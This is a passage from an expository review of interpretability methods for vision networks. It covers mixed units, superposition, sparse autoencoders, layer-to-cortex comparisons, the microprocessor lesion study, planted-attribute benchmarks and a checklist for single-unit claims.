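where z is the earlier feature's activation, d is its output pattern, e is the input pattern of the later feature, and the dot means multiplying the two patterns number by number and adding up the products. If z = 4, d = (1, 2) and e = (3, −1), the contribution is 4 × (3 − 2) = 4. This is the same activation-times-weight calculation that Cammarata and colleagues used for curves, but the weights belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the network.

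A transformer's weights for combining positions depend on the input, so a circuit found for one input may not hold for another. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in a transformer that generates images and holds those weights fixed for each prompt, so its circuits are specific to the prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces circuits in Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that handles images and text. A program calculates the contributions for each prompt and discards the negligible ones, and human experts then work out the final circuit from the rest.

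## When single units are not enough: mixed responses, directions and whole layers

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 were a good place to start tracing because each one has a single main function. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, a label or tuning curve describes only part of its response, and the experimenter may learn more from a combination of units or from the whole layer.

### Mixed units

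Some units look mixed only because English has no word for what they detect. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in a scene-trained GoogLeNet that responds to white ellipsoids and to jets. A jet's body is roughly a white ellipsoid, so the unit may simply detect that shape.

Other combinations are harder to explain away. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, describes a method that synthesises several images for each unit, each starting from the average of a different group of photographs. For one unit in FC6, every starting point produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Unlike the output units, units in FC6 and FC7 also tended to respond to real photographs of a variety of concepts, although a few had a more uniform preferred image, such as an arch.

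However, a hybrid image does not prove that a unit is mixed, so the experimenter has to test each ingredient separately. Suppose a unit responds at 100 to a hybrid of a dog and a bathtub. If it also responds at 60 to a dog alone and 60 to a bathtub alone, it is mixed. If it responds at only 5 to each, it detects the combination, which might help with photographs of people washing dogs.

Counting the classes a unit responds to is also a poor test of whether its responses are mixed. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sadeghi, 2018) listed the classes of the 100 images that most excited each unit in VGG-16. Units in lower layers tended to respond to more classes than units in higher layers. But a unit that detects vertical edges will respond to fences, trees and zebras, and we would not call it mixed. Units in lower layers probably respond to many classes because simple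 features occur in every class.

### Storing three features in two units

One explanation for mixed units is superposition. As *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines it, a network in superposition encodes more features than it has directions at right angles to one another. A layer with two units has only two such directions, because its activations are points on a plane. But it can store three features if they share the plane at angles of 120°:

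- dog's face: (1, 0)
- wheel: (−0.5, 0.87)
- bathtub: (−0.5, −0.87)

A wheel of strength 10 adds ten times its direction to the layer, which gives (−5, 8.7). To read out a feature, a later unit multiplies each of the layer's two values by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog readout | Wheel readout | Bathtub readout |
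|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | −5 | 8.7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bathtub | −5 | −8.7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dog and wheel | 5 | 8.7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readouts are perfect. The dog contributes −5 to the other two sums, but rectification sets them to zero. Interference appears when more features are present. Two features halve each other's readouts, and all three together reduce every readout to zero.

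Interference matters little if the features rarely occur together. If each of three features appears independently in 1% of images, about 3% of images contain at least one, and only about one in a hundred of those contains two or more. A network that stores the three features in two units therefore gains an extra feature but makes occasional errors.

The values in the table are from before rectification. If the two units were rectified, both would output 0 for a bathtub, and the bathtub would be lost. Rectified units need directions without negative numbers, such as (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the wheel and (0.71, 0.71) for the bathtub. A bathtub of strength 10 then gives (7.1, 7.1), and both units are mixed, since the first responds to dogs and bathtubs and the second to wheels and bathtubs. Interference can now make an absent feature seem present. A dog and a wheel together give (10,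 10), which produces a bathtub readout of 14, higher than for a real bathtub of strength 10. A later unit could remove some of these errors with a negative bias, but it would also miss faint bathtubs.

If a layer works this way, the experimenter should describe directions instead of units. Neuroscientists have found or proposed similar codes, in which many cells jointly represent each variable, in several brain areas, especially the motor cortex.

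A direction is not always a complete description either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that scaling up a layer's activations can switch later units on or off. Suppose a later unit subtracts 5 from its input and rectifies the result. An input of 4 gives 0, and an input of 8 gives 3. The direction is the same in both cases, but only the second input has an effect, so the experimenter has to test a direction at several strengths.

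### Whether units are better than random directions

If a layer stores features as directions, its units might be no more meaningful than any other set of axes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued for this view in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They ranked images not used in training by the activation of a single unit, then by a random weighted sum of all the units in the layer.

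In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, while the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer. But they judged the images by eye, without blind ratings or a count of how many directions looked coherent.

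Zhou and colleagues tested the same idea with Network Dissection, which scores how well the region where a unit is active overlaps a labelled concept. They took the 256 channels of Conv5 in a scene-trained AlexNet and rotated the axes at random, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old channels. With only two channels, a rotation by 45° would replace them with

(dog + wheel)/1.41 and (wheel − dog)/1.41

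An image that gave 10 in the dog channel and 0 in the wheel channel now gives 7.1 and −7.1, and both coordinates change with both dogs and wheels.

After a full rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on another set of scenes and on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both.

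The rotation discards no information, because the next layer can undo it with suitable weights. Zhou and colleagues checked this by retraining the fully connected layers of an AlexNet on rotated and on unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the unrotated ones. Two layers can therefore be equally useful to the network even if one is much easier for people to interpret.

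The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the top images show only the extreme end of a direction's responses. Suppose a direction is 0.8 times a dog unit plus 0.6 times a wheel unit, and each unit responds with 50 to 100 to its own object and 0 to the other. Dog images then score 40 to 80 and wheel images 30 to 60. Every image above 60 shows a dog, so the direction looks like a dog detector when judged by its top images. With a cut-off of 40, two-thirds of the wheel images are included too. Network Dissection uses many more of the responses and would give the direction a lower score for including wheels. The random mixture whose top images showed heads is a real example of this.

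The rotation result is the better evidence because it comes from a count over a labelled dataset. The deletion experiments in which real units mattered more than random directions also support it.

Networks with different starting weights also tend to arrive at similar axes. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, paired the units of two networks to maximize the average correlation between partners. Every unit carries equal weight in the pairing, and a unit can divide its weight among several partners if the networks differ in size.

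The equal weighting matters because without it, a large network can score as highly similar to networks that have nothing in common. Suppose two networks of three units each have no similarity to each other, and a third network contains copies of all six units. If each unit in a small network is matched to the most similar unit in the large one, both small networks score 1 against the large network. With equal weights they score 0.5, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in either small network.

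Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated the axes of one network, and the match declined steadily in both early and late convolutional layers. The same happened between networks with different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and different training images. So the units of separately trained networks line up better than chance, but far from perfectly.

They suggest that rectification is the reason, because it acts on each unit separately. For example, rectification turns a layer's values from (6, −8) into (6, 0). Rotating the axes by 45° first changes the values to (−1.4, −9.9), which rectification turns into (0, 0). The choice of axes therefore affects what the next layer receives, so training can push useful features to line up with them.

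The alignment also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet greatly reduced the number of concept detectors, but accuracy barely changed (50.5%, compared with about 50.0% for the standard version). They suspect that normalisation makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. A finding about the units of one network may therefore not hold in another that classifies equally well.

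### Multimodal units in CLIP

Some units respond to images that look very different but are clearly related in meaning. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues studied the convolutional version of CLIP, an image-and-text model. One of its late units responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and pictures of the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared such units to the famous-person cells recorded in epilepsy patients.

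These units are a strong argument for studying units individually, because their tuning predicted an unexpected weakness. If a unit responds to a written word as it does to the object the word names, a written word should be able to mislead the network. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

The same units also show that mixed responses can help the network while misleading the experimenter. An experimenter cannot tell from the spider unit's activation alone whether the image contains an animal, a man in a costume or a word. Other units combine things merely associated in the training data. One that responds to images of the Middle East also responds to images related to terrorism, so a purely geographical label would hide a prejudice the network has learned.

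### Sparse autoencoders

Zhou and colleagues showed that units beat random directions, which leaves open whether some other set of directions would be better still. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for one. It takes the activations x of a layer, converts them into a larger set of features f, and rebuilds the activations from those features:

f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The matrix E and the biases b determine when each feature becomes active. Each column of the matrix D is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activations x̂, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

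|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, so that few are active at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The columns of D have a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the features' activity and lengthening the columns.

In the superposition example, a bathtub produces responses of (7.1, 7.1) in the two rectified units. The autoencoder can rebuild these exactly with the dog and wheel features at 7.1 each, for a total of 14.2, or with the bathtub feature alone at 10. The penalty is lower for the smaller total, so it favours the correct answer, the bathtub.

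If an image contains both a dog and a wheel, the activations are (10, 10). The correct description has a total of 20, but a bathtub of 14 reproduces the same activations with a smaller total, so the autoencoder outputs a bathtub. The method works to the extent that the layer's features really are sparse, and when they are not, it can produce a feature that is not in the image.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ = 2, the best value for a bathtub feature of strength 10 is 9, because the smaller penalty outweighs the small error. A k-sparse autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active features for each input.

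The experimenter still has to measure how each feature responds to images, as with a unit, because a low reconstruction error doesn't show that any feature means something. Gorton's 2024 study, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, is a good example because it started from a family of units whose tuning was already known. Gorton tested the features with drawn curves, as earlier researchers had tested the units.

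Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several gaps in orientation between them. The matches are reassuring because the autoencoder received no information about curves. The features that filled gaps are more interesting because they suggest that the network represents those orientations in combinations of units, which recording one unit at a time would miss. But curves are the easiest case, so success with them is limited evidence that the method would work for features nobody has a hypothesis about.

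Each block of InceptionV1 has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and related features tend to be concentrated in one branch. The curve detectors, for example, are mostly in the branch with 5 by 5 filters. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses autoencoder features to study this specialisation and reports examples of cross-layer superposition, in which a feature is spread over more than one layer. An autoencoder trained on a single layer would capture only part of such a feature. The study concludes that understanding the whole network will require automated ways of interpreting the features.

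Most other recent vision studies concern transformers, including two from 2026. Mohan and colleagues show that tuning methods for single units also work on autoencoder features, and Colin and colleagues show that people can misread features as confidently as they misread units.

A more basic problem is that sparse autoencoders can be unstable. Thomas Fel and colleagues reported in 2025 that training one on similar data can produce a sharply different set of features each time. They worked with several large vision models and, as a remedy, proposed restricting each feature's direction to mixtures of activations that actually occur.

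Some instability is expected. One autoencoder may learn a single feature for dogs, while another learns separate features for long-haired and short-haired dogs, and both can rebuild the activations well. But this means the features found in a layer depend partly on the training run. A feature that reappears in several runs deserves more trust than one that appears once, for the same reason that a unit found in several networks does. An untrained network is also a useful control, because an autoencoder will produce features for any activations it receives.

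### Comparing whole layers with cortex

An experimenter can also avoid choosing units or directions by asking which images a layer treats as similar. The standard summary is the representational dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each image. The entry for images i and j is

d(i, j) = 1 − r(i, j)

where r is the correlation between the two lists of activations that the images produce across the layer. The entry is 0 if the two patterns match perfectly and 2 if they are exactly opposite.

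Suppose a layer has three units and a brain area has four recorded neurons, with these invented responses to three images:

| Image | Three units | Four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bark | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| Flower | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 3 |

For the units, the correlation between stone and bark is 0.5, so their dissimilarity is 0.5. The full comparison is as follows:

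| Pair | Dissimilarity, units | Dissimilarity, neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Stone and bark | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Stone and flower | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Bark and flower | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.98. Both systems respond similarly to stone and bark and differently to the flower, and the comparison doesn't require matching individual units to neurons. With only three pairs, a high correlation can easily arise by chance.

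Wagatsuma, Hidaka and Tamura (2022), in *Analysis based on neural representation of natural object surfaces*, made this comparison with 64 close-up images (2,016 pairs) of natural surfaces such as bark, butterfly wings and fur. The neural data came from earlier macaque recordings of 691 neurons in V1, 494 in V4 and 294 in IT. They trained ten AlexNets from different starting weights and averaged the results.

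The first two layers matched V1 best, and those from the third convolutional layer onwards matched V4 best. The match with IT changed less from layer to layer, and no layer matched IT best, not even the late ones. Wagatsuma and colleagues compared the correlations directly, without adjusting for how reliably each area's neurons had responded, so the smaller sample from IT could be part of the reason. The images also show surfaces without whole objects, which may favour V4 over IT.

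Two brain areas can resemble each other, so a layer might match V4 only because V4 resembles V1. To separate them, Wagatsuma and colleagues calculated partial correlations:

r(L,V4 without V1) = (r(L,V4) − r(V4,V1) r(L,V1)) / √((1 − r(V4,V1)²)(1 − r(L,V1)²))

where L is the layer. For example, if the layer correlates 0.5 with V4 and 0.4 with V1, and the two areas correlate 0.6 with each other, the partial correlation with V4 is 0.26/0.73 = 0.35. In the real data, V4 remained the best match from the fourth layer onwards after the effect of V1 was removed.

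They also tested AlexNets after a single pass through the training images, compared with 90 passes for the finished networks. Every layer of these partly trained networks matched V1 best. The resemblance to V4 therefore depends on extensive training, not just the architecture.

By contrast, almost all single channels correlated below 0.2 with each of the three areas, and the typical value in the convolutional layers was about 0.1. A few channels in the early layers exceeded 0.4 for V1, but none in the middle layers did so for V4. These low correlations are unsurprising, because one channel detects one feature, while a sample of 494 neurons contains many kinds of tuning. They are consistent with the finding by Pospisil and colleagues that single units can predict single V4 neurons. Wagatsuma and colleagues acknowledge that it would be fairer to compare one channel with a group of neurons that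 share its preference.

A match between whole layers is weak evidence of how their units are tuned. Rotating a layer's axes leaves the distances between images unchanged, so a measure based on distances cannot distinguish a layer whose units each detect one feature from one whose units respond to mixtures of features. (The correlation version can change slightly, because it subtracts each image's average over the units.) Khosla and Williams show that this insensitivity can hide differences between pathways and between networks. They compared four networks with human brain scans of three visual pathways, using 1,000 photographs. A method that predicts each part of the scan from any weighted combination of units gave similar rankings for all three pathways and did not distinguish convolutional networks from transformers.

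Under the stricter matching of individual units, networks trained to classify objects best fitted the ventral pathway, which recognises objects. Convolutional networks also fitted it better than transformers did. These results are closer to what neuroscientists would expect, but that is a weak reason to prefer the stricter method. Each point in a brain scan averages over a great many neurons, so even this method did not compare units with single neurons.

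### Feeding brain activity into a network

A correlation between a layer and a brain area does not show that they do the same job, just as a unit's tuning does not show what the network uses it for. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, proposed a test that resembles an intervention. If a layer corresponds to V4, the rest of the network should still recognise the image when activity from V4 replaces the layer's own.

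Brain signals and activations differ in scale and number of channels, so Sexton and Love first fitted a linear translation for each combination of brain area and layer. They fitted it on seven-eighths of the images, then translated the brain activity for the remaining images, inserted the result into VGG-16 and let the later layers compute an answer. They repeated this until every image had been used as a test.

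In two sets of human brain scans, every area drove the network best when its activity was fed into a late layer, even V1, which one would expect to fit an early layer. Electrode recordings from V4 and IT in macaques showed the same pattern. But when Sexton and Love analysed the macaque data in the usual way, by predicting neural activity from the layers, they found the familiar order, with the earlier area, V4, matching earlier layers.

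They explain the difference by distinguishing all the variation in an area from the part that is useful for recognising objects. Most of V4's activity may reflect simple properties of the image, which correlations pick up. A smaller part may carry information about the object's category, sent back from IT, and this part drives the late layers.

The timing of the macaque recordings supports this account. Sexton and Love divided the recordings into 10-millisecond steps and tested whether past activity in one area helped predict later activity in the other. V4 first predicted IT in overall firing, but IT first predicted V4 in the ability to drive the network correctly. Standard AlexNet and VGG networks have no backward connections, so they could not reproduce this exchange.

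One objection is that early layers are harder to drive because they contain much more detail and because small errors in the translation might grow on the way to the output. Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence should require data good enough to do the layer's job. They also added random noise to the activations and found that later layers reduced it. When they used a compressed version of the image's pixels in place of brain activity, the earliest layers gave the best results, so the method does not always produce better results for late layers.

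The pixel control is convincing on that narrow point, but pixels contain nearly everything an early layer needs, while a V1 scan contains a blurred version of it. The noise test is also less reassuring than it looks, because a linear translation makes systematic errors, such as pulling every value towards its average, and these may not fade as random noise does. The results show that V1 scans contain information a late layer can use. They are weaker evidence that V1 functions like a late layer, and the early match that Wagatsuma and colleagues found could still be correct for most of V1's activity.

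### Trading one black box for another

If nobody understands the layer, even a perfect match with V4 would only replace one black box with another. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2021 that computational neuroscience faces a trade-off because models that predict neurons' responses more accurately give scientists less understanding. In her view, writing out a trained network's equations would not help, because they have too many terms for anyone to see how changing one would affect the whole.

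Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses understanding a model with using it to understand the brain. They accept that complex models are harder to understand, but deny that scientists must therefore learn less from them. In their example, five factors determine some behaviour. Bob has a model with two of them and understands it completely, but his predictions are poor. Alice has a model with all five. She makes arithmetic mistakes and always leaves out one factor, but she still predicts the behaviour better than Bob, so Crook and Kästner credit her with understanding it better.

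The distinction is sound, but the example makes Alice's task too easy. She knows what each term in her model stands for and only struggles to calculate with them. A neuroscientist with a trained AlexNet has the opposite problem, because the computer does the arithmetic without error but nobody knows what most of the terms represent. Good predictions alone would not satisfy Chirimuuta, who doubts that they amount to understanding.

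Crook and Kästner propose that the missing knowledge might be obtained by training a network on a task that animals perform, comparing its behaviour with theirs, working out how its units compute the answer, turning the result into hypotheses about the brain, and testing those hypotheses with ordinary neuroscience. Konstantin Willeke and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2023. They synthesised preferred images for V4 neurons, noticed that these resembled images for units in InceptionV1, and suggested using the network to predict how groups of V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours.

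They consider the third step, working out how the units compute the answer, the most doubtful. Their main evidence that it can succeed is the curve circuit, which is in an early layer of InceptionV1, whereas brain activity drove VGG-16 best when it was fed into the network's late layers.

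## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can't check whether tuning curves and deletions explain a layer correctly if nobody knows how the layer works. But they can test these methods on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

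### Lesions and tuning curves in a microprocessor

A processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each). One-bit adders made of logic gates do the addition, and the gates are made of transistors that switch on and off. Engineering students learn all of this, so Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of a processor would look like.

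An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation tracks every transistor and wire, and runs real games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as if they were three behaviours of an animal. The simulator ran only the first ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing.

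They damaged each transistor in turn by holding it permanently on. A game counted as lost if the chip never drew its first frame.

| Games lost after damage to one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

No transistor, including any of these 186, is specialised for Donkey Kong, although a physiologist who found a neuron necessary for one behaviour and not for two others might well call it a neuron for that behaviour. Suppose the damage makes an adder go wrong only when it adds 1 and 1. A game that computes 2 + 1 before its first frame (10 + 01 in binary) never adds two 1s in the same column, so it still runs. A game that computes 3 + 1 (11 + 01) does, and fails. The lesion shows which sums a game happens to need, and the result is unlikely to carry over to a fourth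 game.

To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single smooth peak, but none of the five they plotted directly helps set a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If the screen is dark while the program starts up and bright once it draws the scene, any transistor that switches on more often during drawing will appear tuned to bright pixels.

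Other standard analyses had similar results:

| Analysis | Apparent finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Averaging activity within regions | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | Registers affect the accumulator; two parts of the decoder communicate | The first is true and the second false |
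| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

Some of these findings are correct, but even together they don't reveal the chip's cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording attribute this partly to the behaviours they studied, since starting a game uses many functions at once. The lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also point out that someone who already knew about adders could have searched for them.

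### How far the result applies to networks

The most important difference between this chip and a trained network is where the task is stored. A game is stored in the program on its cartridge, and the chip runs any program it receives, so studying the transistors alone could not have revealed Donkey Kong. AlexNet's task is stored in its weights, which training set to reduce classification errors, so it makes sense to ask what a unit contributes to recognising bedrooms. The chip also uses the same adder for unrelated purposes from one moment to the next, while an AlexNet unit computes the same function of every image.

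The chip and a network also differ in redundancy. Damage to any one of 1,946 transistors, 55% of the chip's total, stops at least one game, whereas deleting one unit from a network often changes its overall accuracy very little. Lesions on the chip therefore make too many parts look important. Single deletions in a network can have the opposite error, which the microprocessor study doesn't test for.

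Jonas and Kording accept that processors and brains differ, and that tuning curves are easier to justify in a highly modular system. But they doubt that brain areas are as modular as people assume, and see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

The reply is convincing for lesions but much less so for tuning. The transistors seemed tuned to brightness because brightness correlated with something else, which can happen in any system.

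### Four errors from the researcher's choice of features

Bae and colleagues used networks to show how such errors arise. They mostly studied output units, such as the truck unit that seemed selective for cars when the test left out trucks. Trucks explained 61% of the variance in its responses and cars only 30%. But 30% would count as a success in many tuning studies, so an acceptable fit doesn't rule out this error.

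In the simulation with logos on the cat and dog pictures, each logo covered 5 by 5 pixels of a 32 by 32 image and was 80% transparent. Bae and colleagues traced the weights back to the pixels and confirmed that the units relied on the logos. Using too narrow a set of images can also hide tuning. Lad and colleagues cite work in which neurons that had seemed uninterpretable showed clear selectivity when tested with more diverse stimuli.

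The third simulation concerns decoders, classifiers that researchers train on recorded activity to find out what information it contains. The network recognised 28% of cats, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Bae and colleagues then trained a linear decoder on the last hidden layer to separate 900 cats from 900 other images. It recognised 82% of new cats, compared with a supposed chance level of 50%. Much of the improvement comes from replacing ten options with two, but a researcher who saw only the second result might conclude that the layer represents cats very well.

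Another problem with the 82% is that Bae and colleagues tested the decoder only on cats. A decoder that answered "cat" every time would have scored 100%. If theirs also called half of the non-cat images cats, its average accuracy over the two groups would be (82 + 50)/2 = 66%. Decoding results therefore need a false-alarm rate, just as claims about single units do.

The fourth simulation concerns noise correlation, the tendency of two neurons to vary together when the same stimulus is repeated. Suppose a researcher treats all pictures of dogs as repeats of one stimulus, but the neurons distinguish breeds. Each of two neurons has an average response of 12 for Pomeranians and 8 for retrievers, with a noise variance of 12. The difference between breeds adds a shared variance of 4, so across an equal mix of the two breeds their responses have a correlation of 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25, even though their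 noise is independent.

Bae and colleagues simulated nine noisy neurons for each output unit. The average correlation among the dog neurons was 0.275 when they distinguished breeds and 0.099 when they did not. An internal rhythm that raised all the neurons' responses for half of the pictures and lowered them for the rest also increased the correlation, from 0.097 to 0.371. An ordinary network has no noise or internal rhythm, so this error matters there only if the researcher treats different images as repeats.

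Most of these simulations used a small fully connected network that was right only 53% of the time. Bae and colleagues repeated them with ResNet18, a convolutional network that was right 94.6% of the time, and found broadly the same errors. The exception was the decoder, which had little room to overstate the network's ability to recognise cats because the network already recognised 85% of them, compared with the decoder's 91%.

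### Planting the answer

A stricter test is to build a known property into a model and see whether a method finds it. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 such models with 18 kinds of planted dependence, such as a bird detector that relies on beaches. Each model combines two existing networks. One scores the object, and the other checks for the planted attribute. If the attribute is missing, the score falls by an amount that depends on a setting α. With α = 0.9, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would score 0.08 elsewhere, and with α = 0.5 it would score 0.4. (The published description multiplies the score by α itself, but that would make 0.9 the weaker dependence, contrary to the results.)

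They used these models to test an automated investigator built on a language model. It proposes an attribute, generates and edits images to test it, and revises its proposal if the scores don't match its predictions. Its descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round. Another language model was given the planted answer and compared these descriptions with those from three simpler methods. For strong dependences, it chose the investigator's descriptions about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

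Ten further models had two planted attributes each. Five required both attributes, e.g. a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and the investigator found both in four of them. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and the investigator found both in only one. Li and colleagues suggest that it stopped searching after finding the first. Five models of each kind are very few, but the second kind behaves like a mixed unit, which is easy to mislabel in the same way, by stopping at the first label that fits.

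This benchmark tests descriptions of a model's output, not of its hidden units. The object detector itself could respond more strongly to some backgrounds, so the planted attribute may not be the only one.

Researchers can also build a known computation into a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Researchers can compile a simple program into a network's weights, or they can train an ordinary network so that swapping activity at chosen places between two inputs changes the output as an explanation chosen in advance predicts. Hand-made circuits are relatively simple, as *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that is not specific to vision, points out, so a method that recovers a ten-line program may still fail on AlexNet.

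Most studies of trained vision models therefore use indirect scores. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and whether the model fails without it, using random circuits for comparison. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features scored higher than circuits of single units. These scores measure agreement with the model. Because nobody knows the true circuit, they can't show whether the researchers' labels for a circuit's parts are right.

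### Testing on networks nobody understands

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that not knowing the answer is an advantage, because researchers who know it may steer the analysis towards it, and because systems with simple planted answers favour methods that find the kind of mechanism people already expect. Lindsay also considers networks a better test than the microprocessor because, like brains, they contain many units that sum weighted inputs in parallel.

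Lindsay proposes grading each analysis by its outcome. The lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret, and the next is for results that suggest an idea too vague to test. Results that lead to a specific experiment rank higher, and they get the top grade if the experiment succeeds. For example, an analysis of a network that reads noisy digits might separate activity related to the digit from activity related to the noise. If so, removing the noise-related activity should improve the network's accuracy. Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and report every outcome, including failures.

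In 2023, Lindsay and David Bau again made the general case that applying neuroscience's methods to artificial networks would test those methods. Northeastern University quotes their view in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, a notice of their paper.

Grading analyses this way is clearly better than judging them by whether the result sounds plausible, but a wrong explanation can still pass. Suppose a hidden unit in the network trained on logos responds to the dog logo, and a researcher takes it for a dog detector. The researcher predicts that deleting the unit will make the network worse at recognizing dogs, and it does. Only a picture that separates the logo from the dog, such as a logo without a dog, would expose the mistake. Systems with known answers are therefore still needed to show how often a method confirms a false explanation.

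### What counts as understanding

Part of the disagreement is about the goal. Lindsay thinks most neuroscientists want a short account of the steps by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Single-unit researchers hope to build this account from descriptions of the parts. Jonas and Kording mention a more practical standard, whether someone could replace a part with a synthetic one, which the hand-written curve detectors partly meet.

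Others doubt that a trained network can be described briefly. Lindsay reports a proposal by Blake Richards and colleagues that neuroscientists describe a system's architecture, objective and learning rule instead, and similar doubts from Timothy Lillicrap and Kording. AlexNet's design and training procedure fit on a few pages, far less space than its 60.9 million weights would need. But they don't show what the network learned. Bae and colleagues used the same architecture and objective with and without logos, and had to look inside the network to confirm that it had learned the logos. Adding the training images would make the description complete, but nobody could work out what the network had learned from a million photographs.

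Predicting the effects of interventions is the easiest standard of understanding to check, but it isn't enough by itself. The chip simulator predicts the effect of every lesion perfectly because it is a copy of the chip, yet someone could run it for years without learning what an adder is. Likewise, a second copy of AlexNet predicts the effect of every deletion in the first. A reasonable standard requires an account to be short enough for a person to reason with and to correctly predict the effects of interventions that nobody has tried yet. By that standard, understanding comes in degrees, and a researcher can understand one family of units without understanding the whole network.

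### When single-unit tuning reveals the algorithm

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that single-neuron tuning can be a sign of the algorithm a system uses, but on two conditions. Biological constraints must limit which algorithms the system can use, and they must also shape the tuning of individual neurons.

Neurons' firing rates cannot be negative, and their activity uses energy. Suppose two neurons must represent two independent quantities, a and b, each spread evenly from −1 to 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, it needs a baseline of 1 to avoid negative rates, so the total average activity is 2. If the neurons instead represent the mixtures (a + b)/1.41 and (a − b)/1.41, each ranges from −1.41 to 1.41 and needs a baseline of 1.41. The total is then 2.83, so pure tuning, with one quantity per neuron, uses less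 energy.

The result depends on the inputs. If the absolute values of a and b never add up to more than 1, the mixtures range only from −0.71 to 0.71. The penalty is then 1.41 for mixed tuning and still 2 for pure tuning.

One example of tuning that reveals an algorithm is a network that sorts the four corners of a square into two classes, with opposite corners belonging together. No straight line on the square separates the classes, but a third coordinate differs between them. If that difference is large, the network uses it directly and needs only two hidden units. If it is small, the network uses four hidden units, one for each corner, because turning a difference of 0.01 into a difference of 1 would take a weight of 100, and training discourages large weights. Recording the hidden units immediately shows which solution the network has learned.

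Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is far from established. Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and they say that vision needs much more work because researchers often don't know the algorithm or even the task. AlexNet only partly meets the conditions. Its units are rectified and its training penalised large weights, but not activity. Visual features are also rarely independent, since eyes appear with faces and wheels with roads. The argument therefore gives equally good reasons to expect some cleanly tuned units and some mixed ones in a convolutional network.

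### A checklist for single-unit claims

These questions apply to any published claim that a unit detects or represents something:

1. How many units did the researchers test, at which stage of the layer, and how many would have passed by chance?
2. Did they measure the tuning on images they had not used to choose the unit?
3. What are the hit rate and the number of false alarms at a stated cut-off, and what do images that produce middling responses show?
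4. Could a simpler or already known property explain the response? Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than three thousand studies may have presented existing knowledge as discovery because they skipped such a comparison. For number tuning, a suitable rival model would contain only dot size, area and edge length.
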